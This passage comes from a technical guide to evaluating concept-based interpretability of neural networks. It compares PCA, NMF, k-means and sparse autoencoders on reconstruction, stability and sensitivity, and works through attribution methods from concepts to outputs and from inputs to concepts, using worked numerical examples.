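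Both distances can be perfect even when every reconstruction is wrong. For example, if half the activations equal v1 and half equal v2, a faulty concept model could reconstruct each v1 as v2 and each v2 as v1. The cloud of reconstructions would then be identical to the cloud of activations, and every reconstruction would be a real activation, so both distances would be zero, but the relative error would be 0.89. These measures can therefore supplement the reconstruction error but not replace it.

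### PCA, k-means and NMF in 2023

A 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues shows how to read these numbers together, though it predates most of the autoencoders in the previous section and is now mainly of historical interest. They took activations from the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, for ten ImageNet classes with about 16,000 images each, and fitted each class separately. The table gives the averages in the order EfficientNetV2 / ResNet50 / MobileNetV2. Lower values are better in every row except the share of zeros.

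| | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 |
| Share of zeros in the codes | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Instability across data subsets | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
| Distance between distributions | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 |
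| OOD score | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

PCA reconstructs best, k-means is sparsest and most stable, and NMF falls between them on all three measures. The first two results follow from how the methods work. K-means allows only one active concept at a time and 95% of its coefficients are zero, which implies 20 concepts per class. If NMF also had 20, it used between 6 and 11 of them at a time.

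The sizes of the gaps matter more than the ranking, because NMF's relative error is only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's, while its instability is less than half as large. That is a good trade, and Fel and colleagues chose NMF for the rest of their work. All three methods still reconstruct the activations poorly. On MobileNetV2, even PCA had an error of 0.73, so it missed more than half of the activations' squared length.

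NMF does not always rank in the middle in the last two rows. It has the lowest distance between distributions on EfficientNetV2 and ties with k-means on the OOD score for the other two networks. Distances depend on the scale of the activations, so comparing these rows is safest within a single network.

### Stability across data subsets and random seeds

Fel and colleagues measured stability by fitting each method several times on subsets of 1,000 images. They paired the atoms of different fits using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total score, and compared each pair by cosine similarity. A principal component and its negative describe the same axis, so a check on PCA should ignore the sign of the cosine to avoid counting a flipped axis as a different concept.

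Stability alone doesn't show that an encoder is useful, because one that always found the same useless direction would score perfectly. Different dictionaries can also get high similarity scores in low dimensions. If one fit of the two-atom example returns v1 and v2 and another returns the plain neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matched cosines are 1 and 0.8, although the second fit has missed concept 2.

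For sparse autoencoders, stability also depends on the amount of training data. When Ghosh and colleagues compared their smaller runs with the 500-million reference, they matched each concept's encoder weights and decoder weights separately. A concept has a "counterpart" if both matchings pick the same concept in the reference. It counts as "shared" only if both cosines also reach 0.7. The results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were:

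| Autoencoder | Activations | Concepts with a counterpart | Shared concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Finding a concept's counterpart in another run is weak evidence that the two have the same meaning. In one weakly aligned pair, the smaller run's concept responded to the word "average" and the reference run's to mathematical formatting. In a pair with medium alignment, a concept for medical topics was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code. Only the strongly aligned example, comparative adjectives followed by words like "than", had the same meaning in both runs.

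Even the stricter figures may overstate the agreement. In two of these three pairs, the concept has the same index number in both dictionaries, which is unlikely with thousands of concepts unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, part of the agreement comes from that shared start, and the low match Paulo and Belrose found between seeds suggests that a new seed would lower it.

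Unstable concepts may matter less than their number suggests. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, which found that concepts that vary with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur from run to run. If so, two fits can recover the same subspace but divide it into different concepts. This is reassuring for reconstructing activations, but not for making claims about a single concept. Before making such a claim, it makes sense to refit with another seed and check that the concept comes back.

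### Whether a concept is active when it should be

Researchers can test a concept's label by having a language model use the label to predict which new passages will activate the concept. Ghosh and colleagues found that scores on this test did not rise consistently with more training data, so these scores can also be good when the concepts are unstable.

The inputs that activate a learned concept do not show which inputs it missed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats human concepts and learned ones as sets of inputs. A learned concept detects a human one if it is active on every member of the human concept's set, and separates it if it is also inactive on everything else. Suppose a learned concept for harmful requests is active on 60 of 100 harmful requests and on nothing else. All of its activating examples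 would be harmful requests, but it would miss the other 40, so it would neither detect nor separate the human concept.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for these misses. They call the share of suitable texts that activate a concept its sensitivity, and estimate it in four steps:

1. Collect 15 short excerpts that activate the concept.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten new texts with the same property. The prompt contains no description of the concept, because descriptions tended to be too general.
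3. Run the new texts through the network and the encoder.
4. Compute the share of new texts that activate the concept.

They applied this to a Gemma Scope autoencoder with a million concepts. Most concepts scored well, but of 1,347 concepts with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

A low score could also mean that the language model wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their concept, mixed with controls. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the concept, and rated only one of the 62 unrelated. So the low scores seem to come from the concepts rather than the generated texts.

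One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. If a dictionary has atoms for both "maths" and "algebra", the sparsity constraint pushes the encoder to leave "maths" inactive on algebra texts. The "maths" concept then means something like "maths except algebra", which is hard to guess from its best examples. More atoms create more chances for this, and across seven kinds of autoencoder, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

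The test leaves out concepts that are too rare to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and those that become inactive when the surrounding text is shortened. For the million-concept autoencoder, these rules removed 79% of the sample. The remaining concepts are probably simpler than average, so the dictionary as a whole may be less sensitive than these results suggest.

### Discoveries that could be chance

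Large dictionaries also make false discoveries more likely. Suppose a researcher tests 32,768 concepts for a link with positive film reviews, with a 5% false-positive rate for each test. Even if no concept has a link, about 1,640 will appear to have one.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with "knockoffs", a method from statistics. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a concept's strengths. It has the same correlations with the other concepts as the original does, but it carries no extra information about the label. A classifier learns to predict the label from originals and knockoffs together, and each concept gets the score

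W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the knockoff|.

If a concept has no link with the label, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive scores arose by chance. The method picks the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of concepts with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1,

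which keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active concepts of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. It selected 129 concepts at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 concepts scored below −0.158. We should expect up to about 13 of the 129 selections to be false.

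The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of concepts are noise or spurious correlations. It gave no evidence that those concepts help predict sentiment, but a concept for French names or quotation marks could be sound and still fail. Enkhbayar also calls the concepts with the most negative scores misleading, although the method relies on chance alone producing some negative scores. The 10% guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs mimic the originals. The knockoffs are generated as if concept strengths followed a bell curve, which is a poor description of a sparse code full of zeros.

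The knockoff test also doesn't show whether the concepts reflect anything the network learned. One control is to fit the same kind of encoder to a copy of the network with random, untrained weights, then run the same labelling and scoring. Readable concepts can appear there too. In an untrained language model, the word "lemon" still enters as the same vector every time, so an encoder can find a "lemon" concept even though the network has learned nothing about lemons. Only the difference in scores between the trained and untrained networks is evidence about training.

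Comparing the learned dictionary with a random one tests the fit. The researcher replaces the learned atoms with random directions, computes the best codes for them and repeats the checks with the same number of active concepts. The limit on active concepts keeps the comparison fair, because enough random atoms can reconstruct anything. In the two-atom example, any two atoms that aren't parallel give zero error if strengths may be negative. A random direction also carries some meaning, since it still measures something about activations that the trained network produced. If learned atoms score only slightly better than random ones on interpretability, the scores may come more from the labelling method than from the dictionary.

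### Plain neurons as a baseline

The hardest baseline to beat is the network's own neurons. Used as a concept model for an MLP's hidden layer, they reconstruct activations exactly, so the network's loss is unchanged and every reconstruction is a real activation. Refitting cannot change the dictionary because there is nothing to fit. The reconstruction and stability checks therefore cannot show that a fitted encoder is better than neurons. The reason to fit one must be sparser codes, clearer concepts or more useful explanations. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder codes, which weakens the argument from sparsity.

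The evidence on how clear neurons are has shifted since 2023, when Bricken and colleagues' rater gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, though the share depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Looking only at strong activations in smaller samples, Cammarata puts the share without arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He regards any such number as a rough guide and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

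Cammarata's experiment with image models is better evidence against superposition than the percentages are. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated features when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have mixed more. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

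Cammarata's method depends on finding a theme that unites a neuron's inputs, but a determined reader can find one in almost anything. Sometimes the theme is clearly real. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded to "pr", to some Bengali and to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When decoded, the strings were words with "pr". The V-shape reading of the cat-and-car neuron also has some independent support, because the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

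Neel Nanda replied that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. The disagreement is partly about words. Zhang and colleagues argue that a neuron is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary, so anyone who has the concept "V-shaped front" sees one meaning where others see two. Nanda's other objection, in the Hindustan Times, is harder to answer, namely that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since the neuron could play a different part in combination with others.

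*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) avoids some of the argument about themes by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in texts about one of the Gospel writers and in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. This neuron's effect on the output is simple, even though the texts that activate it look unrelated and an automatic description of them never mentions the name.

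Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Because this is a share of cases rather than of neurons, it does not confirm Cammarata's 90%. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An explanation in terms of neurons may therefore be very long, even if each neuron's part is readable.

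Shone and Dunlap's follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether selected neurons are useful. It reports that they detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and that they steered models about as well as trained methods did. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, tests descriptions of neurons by using them to predict activations and to write new inputs that should activate the neuron, with random directions as a baseline. These are better tests than asking whether a description sounds right, and fitted concepts should be tested the same way.

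For an MLP's hidden layer, it is reasonable to try neurons first and use an encoder only if it does better on the task. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so random directions and PCA are the simplest alternatives there.

### Whether explanations help someone predict the network

An explanation should help its reader predict what the network will do. ConSim, which Antonin Poché and others introduced in 2025, measures this, and Poché and colleagues include it in Interpreto as a test of general usefulness. A language model, standing in for the user, receives the concept explanations and predicts the network's outputs on new inputs. The score depends on how often these predictions match the network's actual outputs, including its incorrect ones.

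The result means little without a control that receives no explanations. If a classifier labels 95% of film reviews correctly, a language model can predict about 95% of its outputs just by reading the reviews. The explanations can help only with the remaining 5%, so it makes sense to include many inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Someone who knows the subject well also needs less help than a typical user, and a language model may use a long list of concepts that would overwhelm a person.

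ConSim tests the concepts, their labels and their presentation together, so a good score supports the whole explanation. A bad score does not show which part failed, but changing one part at a time helps to find it. If new labels for the same concepts raise the score, the old labels were at least part of the problem. Replacing the fitted concepts with an equal number of labelled neurons tests directly whether the encoder was worth fitting.

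## Measuring what each concept contributes to the output

A concept can account for much of an activation and still make no difference to the prediction. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass. The encoder may need a grass concept to reproduce the activation well, but the network might recognise the dog just as easily without it. Someone who sees "grass" among the strongest concepts could wrongly conclude that the network relies on it.

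In the two-atom example, the output is y = a1 + 0.5·a2, so a third concept with the atom (0.45, −0.89) would add 0.45 to the output through the first coordinate and subtract the same amount through the second. Removing this concept would leave the output unchanged, even if it made up most of the activation.

Concept-to-output attribution reveals such cases by tracing how the code z affects the output through the decoder and g. This doesn't use the encoder's derivative, so NMF works as well here as a sparse autoencoder.

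### The gradient from concepts to output

Interpreto computes this attribution in five steps:

1. Run the input through h and encode the activation as z.
2. Decode z, put the reconstruction in place of the activation and run g.
3. Choose an output, such as the score of one class, and backpropagate from it to z. This gives ∂y/∂zi for every concept at once.
4. Multiply each derivative by the concept's strength.
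5. Divide the results by the sum of their absolute values, taken over all concepts and tokens.

The user can turn off steps 4 and 5. The code stops with an error if the decoder is not differentiable, but it does not check whether the encoder is.

In the two-atom example, the output weights are w = (1, 0.5), and both derivatives are 1, since w·v1 = 1 and w·v2 = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. For the code (1, 2), step 4 gives contributions of 1 and 2, which add up to the output of 3. Step 5 turns them into 0.33 and 0.67.

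The inflated ReLU code (2.2, 2.6) gives contributions of 2.2 and 2.6, totalling 4.8. Step 5 normalises these to 0.46 and 0.54. The shares look reasonable, but they don't show that the total is 60% too high, so it is worth turning off the normalisation at least once and comparing the output for the reconstruction with the network's real output.

### Five ways to score a concept

Fel and colleagues point out that any method for scoring pixels can also score concepts if it is applied to the code z instead of the image. Here y(z) = g(Vz) is the output when the code is z. The table gives five scores, the computation each needs when k concepts are active, and its value for each concept in the code (1, 2). The last column uses a modified network whose output cannot exceed 1.

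| Method | Score of concept i | Runs of g | y = a1 + 0.5·a2 | Same, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂y/∂zi | 1 forward, 1 backward | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient × strength | zi · ∂y/∂zi | 1 forward, 1 backward | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | zi · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂zi (αz) dα | About 30 forward and backward | (1, 2) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| Occlusion | y(z) − y(z with zi = 0) | k + 1 forward | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
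| Total Sobol index | E[Var(y(z⊙m) given all mj except mi)] / Var(y(z⊙m)) | 32·(k + 2) forward | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.48, 0.84) |

The plain gradient, which TCAV, ACE and ICE use, measures how the output would respond to a tiny increase in a concept's strength. It ignores how strong the concept already is, so it can give a strong concept and a weak one the same score. Multiplying the gradient by the concept's strength separates the two and gives inactive concepts a score of zero.

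Both scores depend only on the network's behaviour very close to z. In the capped network, the uncapped sum is 3, so a small change to either concept leaves the output at 1 and both gradients are zero. Class probabilities have a similar problem because their gradients almost vanish when the probability is close to 1, which is a good reason to explain the raw class scores instead.

Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from the zero code to z. In the capped network, the output rises over the first third of this line and then stays flat, so each concept's score is a third of its strength. The scores always add up to y(z) − y(0), which is 1 here. However, codes along the line can produce activations that the network never produces, and a different starting point can give different scores.

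Occlusion removes one concept and measures how much the output falls. It requires no gradient, and the score is easy to explain. It fails when concepts can substitute for each other. In the capped network, either concept alone is enough for an output of 1, so removing either one changes nothing. If the output instead needs both concepts, removing either one reduces it to zero, and the two scores add up to twice the output.

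The total Sobol index, which CRAFT uses, accounts for such interactions. CRAFT multiplies each concept's strength by a random number mi between 0 and 1. The index for concept i is the share of the output's variance that would remain if all the random numbers except mi were fixed. In the linear network, the indices are proportional to the squared contributions, 1 and 4, and add up to 1. With the cap, they add up to 1.32 because the variance from the interaction counts towards both concepts. Because of the squaring, a concept that lowers the output by 2 scores the same as one that raises it by 2.

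The Sobol index also requires the most computation of the five. With Fel and colleagues' setting of 32 random designs, it needs 704 runs of g for 20 active concepts and 2,624 for 80. This is practical when g is only the last layer of an image classifier, but not when g is most of a large language model and there are thousands of inputs to explain.

Every score in the table except the plain gradient uses a strength of zero to represent the absence of the concept. This suits NMF and most sparse autoencoders. PCA and ICA measure strengths from the mean, so zero is the concept's average strength, and setting a strength to zero doesn't remove the concept.

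### Deletion, insertion and μ-fidelity

The methods can disagree, and Fel and colleagues adapted three tests from work on pixels to compare them.

Concept deletion sets the concepts to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring concept, and records the output after each step. The result is the area under the curve of these outputs, and a smaller area is better because it means the output fell early. In the linear example, deleting concept 2 first gives outputs of 3, 1 and 0 and an area of 2.5. Deleting concept 1 first gives outputs of 3, 2 and 0 and an area of 3.5.

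Concept insertion starts from an empty code and adds the concepts back, again from highest score to lowest, so a larger area is better. In this example, the area is 3.5 if concept 2 is added first and 2.5 if concept 1 is. The plain gradient doesn't determine which of the two to add first.

μ-fidelity uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It removes many random sets S of a fixed number of concepts and computes the correlation

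μF = corr( sum of the scores in S, y(z) − y(z without S) ).

A value of 1 means that the scores predict the effect of removing a set of concepts perfectly, up to a constant factor and offset.

### Why four methods are optimal when g is linear

Fel and colleagues proved in 2023 that, when g is linear, four methods get the best possible result on all three tests: gradient × strength, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. RISE scores a concept by the average output when that concept stays at full strength and the others are reduced by random amounts. The theorems apply to the penultimate layer of a typical image classifier, because only a matrix multiplication and the addition of a constant remain after it.

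The proof begins by writing the output as a sum of separate contributions,

y = d + c1 + c2 + … + ck, with ci = zi·(w·vi),

where d is a constant. Removing a set of concepts then lowers the output by the sum of their contributions, whatever else is still present. After n deletions, the output is as low as possible if the n concepts with the largest contributions are gone. The best set of n + 1 concepts always contains a best set of n, so a single order is optimal at every step, and it also minimises the area. The same order is best for insertion.

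All four methods produce this order. Gradient × strength, integrated gradients and occlusion all equal ci. The paper's appendix mistakenly gives integrated gradients an extra factor of ½, but this doesn't affect the ranking. RISE equals ½·ci plus a constant that is the same for every concept. The sum of any of these scores over a set is therefore a positive multiple of the fall in output, plus a constant, so the μ-fidelity correlation is 1.

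The gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over small random changes to the code, fail because they leave out zi. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over the same changes, which is zero for every concept because the gradient of a linear function is constant. The Sobol index gives the right order only if no contribution is negative.

These theorems compare ways of scoring a given code, but the code itself may be wrong. All three tests compare reconstructions with other reconstructions, not with the network's real output. For the ReLU code (2.2, 2.6), gradient × strength therefore still has a μ-fidelity of 1, although the contributions add up to 4.8.

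### What the final normalisation changes

Most language models normalise the last residual vector before multiplying it by the output matrix. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the square root of its mean squared coordinate and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds constants. Only the division breaks linearity, because the divisor depends on all the concepts together.

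The theorems hold if the split point comes after the normalisation. Interpreto's documentation includes such a split in BERT's head for predicting masked words, after which only a matrix multiplication and an added constant remain. The theorems cover the raw token scores there, but not the probabilities. Most residual-stream autoencoders use activations from before the normalisation, so the theorems don't apply to them.

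Adding a simple RMSNorm to the two-atom example shows how scores can fail to add up to the output. The divisor for a = (2.2, 1.6) is 1.92, so the output is 3/1.92 = 1.56. Removing either concept lowers the output to 1.41, so occlusion scores each concept 0.15, and the two scores add up to only a fifth of the output. Gradient × strength gives 0.06 and −0.06, which sum to zero. This happens for any dictionary whose decoder adds no constant, because scaling all strengths by the same factor scales the vector and its divisor equally and leaves the output unchanged.

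Integrated gradients are also unreliable here. Near the zero code, the divisor is tiny and the gradients are very large, so the scores depend on the small number that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero. Starting the integration from the code of an average activation should avoid this.

A common remedy is to hold the divisor at its original value. The rest of the network is then linear, and the contributions become 0.52 and 1.04, which add up to 1.56. The four methods agree again, but they are optimal for the network with the fixed divisor. Fixing the divisor should be a good approximation when one concept out of many is removed, and a poor one late in a deletion test, when little of the vector is left. The divisor cannot change the model's top prediction, because RMSNorm divides all the token scores by the same positive number.

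In text classifiers such as BERT and DistilBERT, g is non-linear even when the network is split after the last transformer layer, because the classification head multiplies the final vector by a matrix and applies a non-linearity (tanh in BERT, ReLU in DistilBERT) before the last matrix. For these models, and for any earlier split point, the theorems give no reason to trust one of the four methods over another, so it makes sense to run the tests on the model in question.

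### Keeping the error as a separate term

The error e = a − â also contributes to the output. For a linear g without an added constant,

y = c1 + c2 + … + ck + w·e.

The ReLU code reconstructs (2.2, 1.6) as (3.76, 2.08), so the error is (−1.56, −0.48) and contributes −1.56 − 0.24 = −1.8. Adding this to the concepts' contributions gives the full output, 2.2 + 2.6 − 1.8 = 3. An error term more than half as large as the output is a sign that the concepts' contributions mean little by themselves.

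When g is not linear, leaving out the error also changes the point at which the gradient is computed. Interpreto passes only the reconstruction Vz through g, so it explains a network whose output may differ from the real one. The alternative is to compute g(Vz + e) with e held constant. At the original concept strengths this equals g(a), so the gradient describes the real network.

Sparse feature circuits, which Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, use this approach. The method fits autoencoders at many places in a language model and builds a graph in which each concept is a node and each autoencoder's error is another node. It compares two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and asks which nodes account for the difference in the verb that the model predicts. If zi′ and e′ are the values on the second input, the approximate effects of swapping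 them in are

∂y/∂zi · (zi′ − zi) for a concept, and ∇g(a) · (e′ − e) for the error.

The nodes with the largest effects make up the circuit. Nobody can label an error node, but its score measures how much of the behaviour the labelled concepts leave unexplained. Measuring the connections between concepts at different layers also requires derivatives through the later encoder.

A code can be wrong even when its error contributes little to the output. The code (3, 0), which an autoencoder trained only on the output might learn, leaves an error of (−0.8, 1.6). The error's contribution to the output is −0.8 + 0.8 = 0, so concept 1 gets credit for the whole output and concept 2 gets none. Checking the size of the error as well as its contribution would reveal the problem.

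### Objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue against using deletion at all. They object first that setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may disturb others, and second that the remaining code can produce an activation unlike any the network meets in practice, which makes the network's behaviour unpredictable. For example, deleting "dog" but keeping "dog's nose" leaves a combination that no photograph would produce. The second objection has little force when g is linear, because a linear function treats unusual activations in the same way as ordinary ones, but it is much more serious when the split point is in the middle of a network.

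Their alternative checks whether a reader could calculate the network's outputs from the explanation with simple arithmetic. For each class, they multiply every concept's strength by its importance, add up the results and compare the total with the network's real score. This test would detect the inflated ReLU code, because the total would be 4.8 instead of 3. The test is designed for the final linear layer, so it cannot replace deletion at earlier layers.

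Kumar and Ahuja compared this measure with two older ones by replacing parts of a perfect explanation with random numbers. The measure used with ICE still gave a perfect score when all the importances were random, because it doesn't use them. The one used with ConceptSHAP, a method described below, trains a small neural network to predict the outputs from the concepts. In one version, the network's accuracy was 9% for the perfect explanation and 98% for a completely random one. Under their own measure, an explanation with random importances still predicted the right top class 97.5% of the time, but the rank correlation across all classes fell from 1 to 0.13, so top-class accuracy alone would have missed most of the error.

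### From one input to a whole class

The scores so far explain single inputs, and there are several ways to summarise them for a class. Fel and colleagues find the most important concept for each image and compute two numbers for each concept. Prevalence is based on how many images have the concept as their most important one, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images. The concept of a pile of round, yellow objects was unreliable, with an accuracy of only 40%. The same scores help to explain mistakes, such as when the network mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, or a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

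Poché and colleagues instead average the absolute scores over all texts in a class. Their example uses 1,000 news articles and a DistilBERT news-topic classifier, with 20 concepts for each predicted class. The scores for each text add up to 1, so 20 equally important concepts would each average 0.05. The top concept for sports averaged 0.112 and the top five together had just under 45% of the total, so no single concept dominated. Computing these scores before labelling saves money, because the user can then pay a language model to label only the important concepts. Absolute values hide the direction of the effect, so a concept that counts against "sports" can rank as highly as one that counts for it.

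Averages over a whole dataset also favour concepts that are often active. If a concept is active on 2% of texts and removing it changes the label of half of them, its average effect is only 1%. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a global effect, averaged over all texts, from a conditional effect, averaged only over texts where the concept is active. In this example, the conditional effect is 50%.

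### Results for text classifiers

Le Bail and colleagues also introduce ClassifSAE, a sparse autoencoder for text classifiers. It is a TopK autoencoder with two additions. The first is a small linear classifier, trained alongside the autoencoder to reproduce the language model's predicted label from a chosen subset of the concepts. This pushes the information relevant to the task into that subset. The second is a penalty that discourages any concept from being active on more than 10% of the texts in a batch. Neither addition requires running the language model during training.

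They compared it with four other methods on seven language models and four tasks: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. Each method had 20 concepts. ConceptSHAP learns concepts that preserve the classifier's predictions, and HI-Concept adds a loss that rewards concepts whose removal changes those predictions. The table shows how often removing one concept changed the predicted label, counting only texts on which the concept was active. The average share of such texts is in brackets.

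| Method | BERT | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 2.5% (100%) | 3.1% (100%) | 3.7% (100%) |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% (38%) | 2.9% (32%) | 2.4% (25%) |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% (39%) | 26.2% (59%) | 7.3% (61%) |
| TopK autoencoder | 2.0% (20%) | 9.0% (35%) | 16.0% (42%) |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% (10%) | 12.0% (10%) | 17.6% (10%) |

HI-Concept's concepts had the largest effects on six of the seven models, as expected, since its training rewards large effects. ClassifSAE came first on the seventh, Llama, but only when effects are measured conditionally. Multiplying each conditional effect by the share of active texts gives a global effect on Llama of roughly 1.8% for ClassifSAE, 4.5% for HI-Concept and 6.7% for the TopK autoencoder, which puts ClassifSAE last of the three. The conditional ranking is better for explaining a single prediction, and the global one for finding what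 the classifier relies on most.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. For the model DeBERTa, removing an active HI-Concept concept changed the predicted label in 81% of cases on news topics but only 11% on offensive tweets. All the results come from a single random seed, so small gaps between methods may be due to chance.

A poor reconstruction may also inflate the scores. The test compares the labels before and after removing a concept, but both labels come from reconstructions. For tweet sentiment, the TopK autoencoder's reconstructions of Llama's activations preserved the original label only 70.5% of the time, and removing an active concept changed the label in 28.8% of cases. Perhaps the reconstructions left many tweets close to the boundary between two labels, where almost any change would switch the label.

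Influential concepts were not always easy to understand. Le Bail and colleagues measured a concept's coherence by using a separate model to score the similarity of the texts that activate it. ClassifSAE scored highest on all seven models, while HI-Concept scored below ConceptSHAP on all of them. This measure favors concepts that correspond to topics and may score a concept such as negation too low, because negation can occur in texts about anything.

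They also removed several concepts at once from Pythia-1B's news classifier to test how much the concepts' effects overlap. They grouped the concepts by the class on which each was most active, then removed growing shares of each group. At first, accuracy fell less for the plain TopK autoencoder than for the other methods, but the drop caught up with ClassifSAE's once a whole group was removed. This suggests that the TopK autoencoder's concepts could substitute for each other, as in the capped example, so removing them one at a time understated the group's importance.

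## Tracing a concept back to the input: differentiable and non-differentiable encoders

Input-to-concept attribution aims to identify which words or pixels made a concept active. The path from the input to a concept runs through the encoder, so gradient methods need a differentiable encoder. People use "differentiable" for two separate properties.

An encoder can be differentiable in two senses. The first concerns whether gradient descent can fit the encoder, which depends on how the loss changes with the encoder's weights. The second concerns whether a concept strength zi has a usable derivative with respect to the activation a once the weights are fixed. Only the second matters for attribution, and an encoder can have one property without the other. NMF finds its dictionary by alternating least squares, with no gradient descent through an encoder, yet its codes have a derivative with respect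 to a almost everywhere. JumpReLU needs a substitute derivative to train its thresholds, but not to attribute an active concept.

### The chain rule from input to concept

The chain rule for input-to-concept attribution has two factors:

∂zi/∂x = (∂zi/∂a) · (∂a/∂x).

The first factor is a row of p numbers, one for each coordinate of the activation. The second is a huge table, which software never builds. Instead, as Fel and colleagues describe for CRAFT, it computes the row v = ∂zi/∂a, treats it as a constant and backpropagates from the single number v·h(x) to the input. This takes one backward pass through h for each concept. CRAFT uses 25 concepts and images of about 50,000 pixels, so working backwards from the concepts takes far less computation than working forwards from every pixel.

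Suppose the input in the two-atom example is the text "fresh lemons", and h adds up one vector per word. "Fresh" contributes (1, 0), or concept 1 with strength 1. "Lemons" contributes (1.2, 1.6), or concept 2 with strength 2. The activation is again (2.2, 1.6), and a good attribution method should trace concept 1 to "fresh" and concept 2 to "lemons". Since this h is linear, gradient × input scores each word by the dot product of the row ∂zi/∂a with the word's vector.

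In real language models, every token has its own code, so the user has to choose the token at which to explain zi. Words are also discrete, so gradient methods differentiate with respect to the embedding vectors and then combine the results for each word.

### Where each encoder has a derivative

In the table, wi is the encoder's row of weights for concept i.

| Encoder | ∂zi/∂a while the concept is active | ∂zi/∂a while it is inactive | What happens when it switches on |
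|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, ICA | The same row everywhere | The same row | It has no switch |
| ReLU | wi | 0 | Strength rises smoothly from 0 |
| TopK | wi | 0 | Strength jumps to that of the concept it replaces |
| JumpReLU, and BatchTopK after training | wi | 0 | Strength jumps from 0 to the threshold |
| Matching pursuit | A combination of the chosen atoms | 0 | Strength can jump |
| k-means | 0 | 0 | Strength jumps from 0 to 1 |
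| NMF | A row computed from all the active atoms | 0 | Strength rises smoothly from 0 |

PCA and ICA compute each strength as a weighted sum of the centred coordinates, so the weights are the derivative. In the example, PCA's rows are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). If ICA recovers the two atoms, its rows are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), up to scale. ICA's first row then correctly gives "fresh" a score of 1 for concept 1 and "lemons" a score of 1.2 − 0.75·1.6 = 0.

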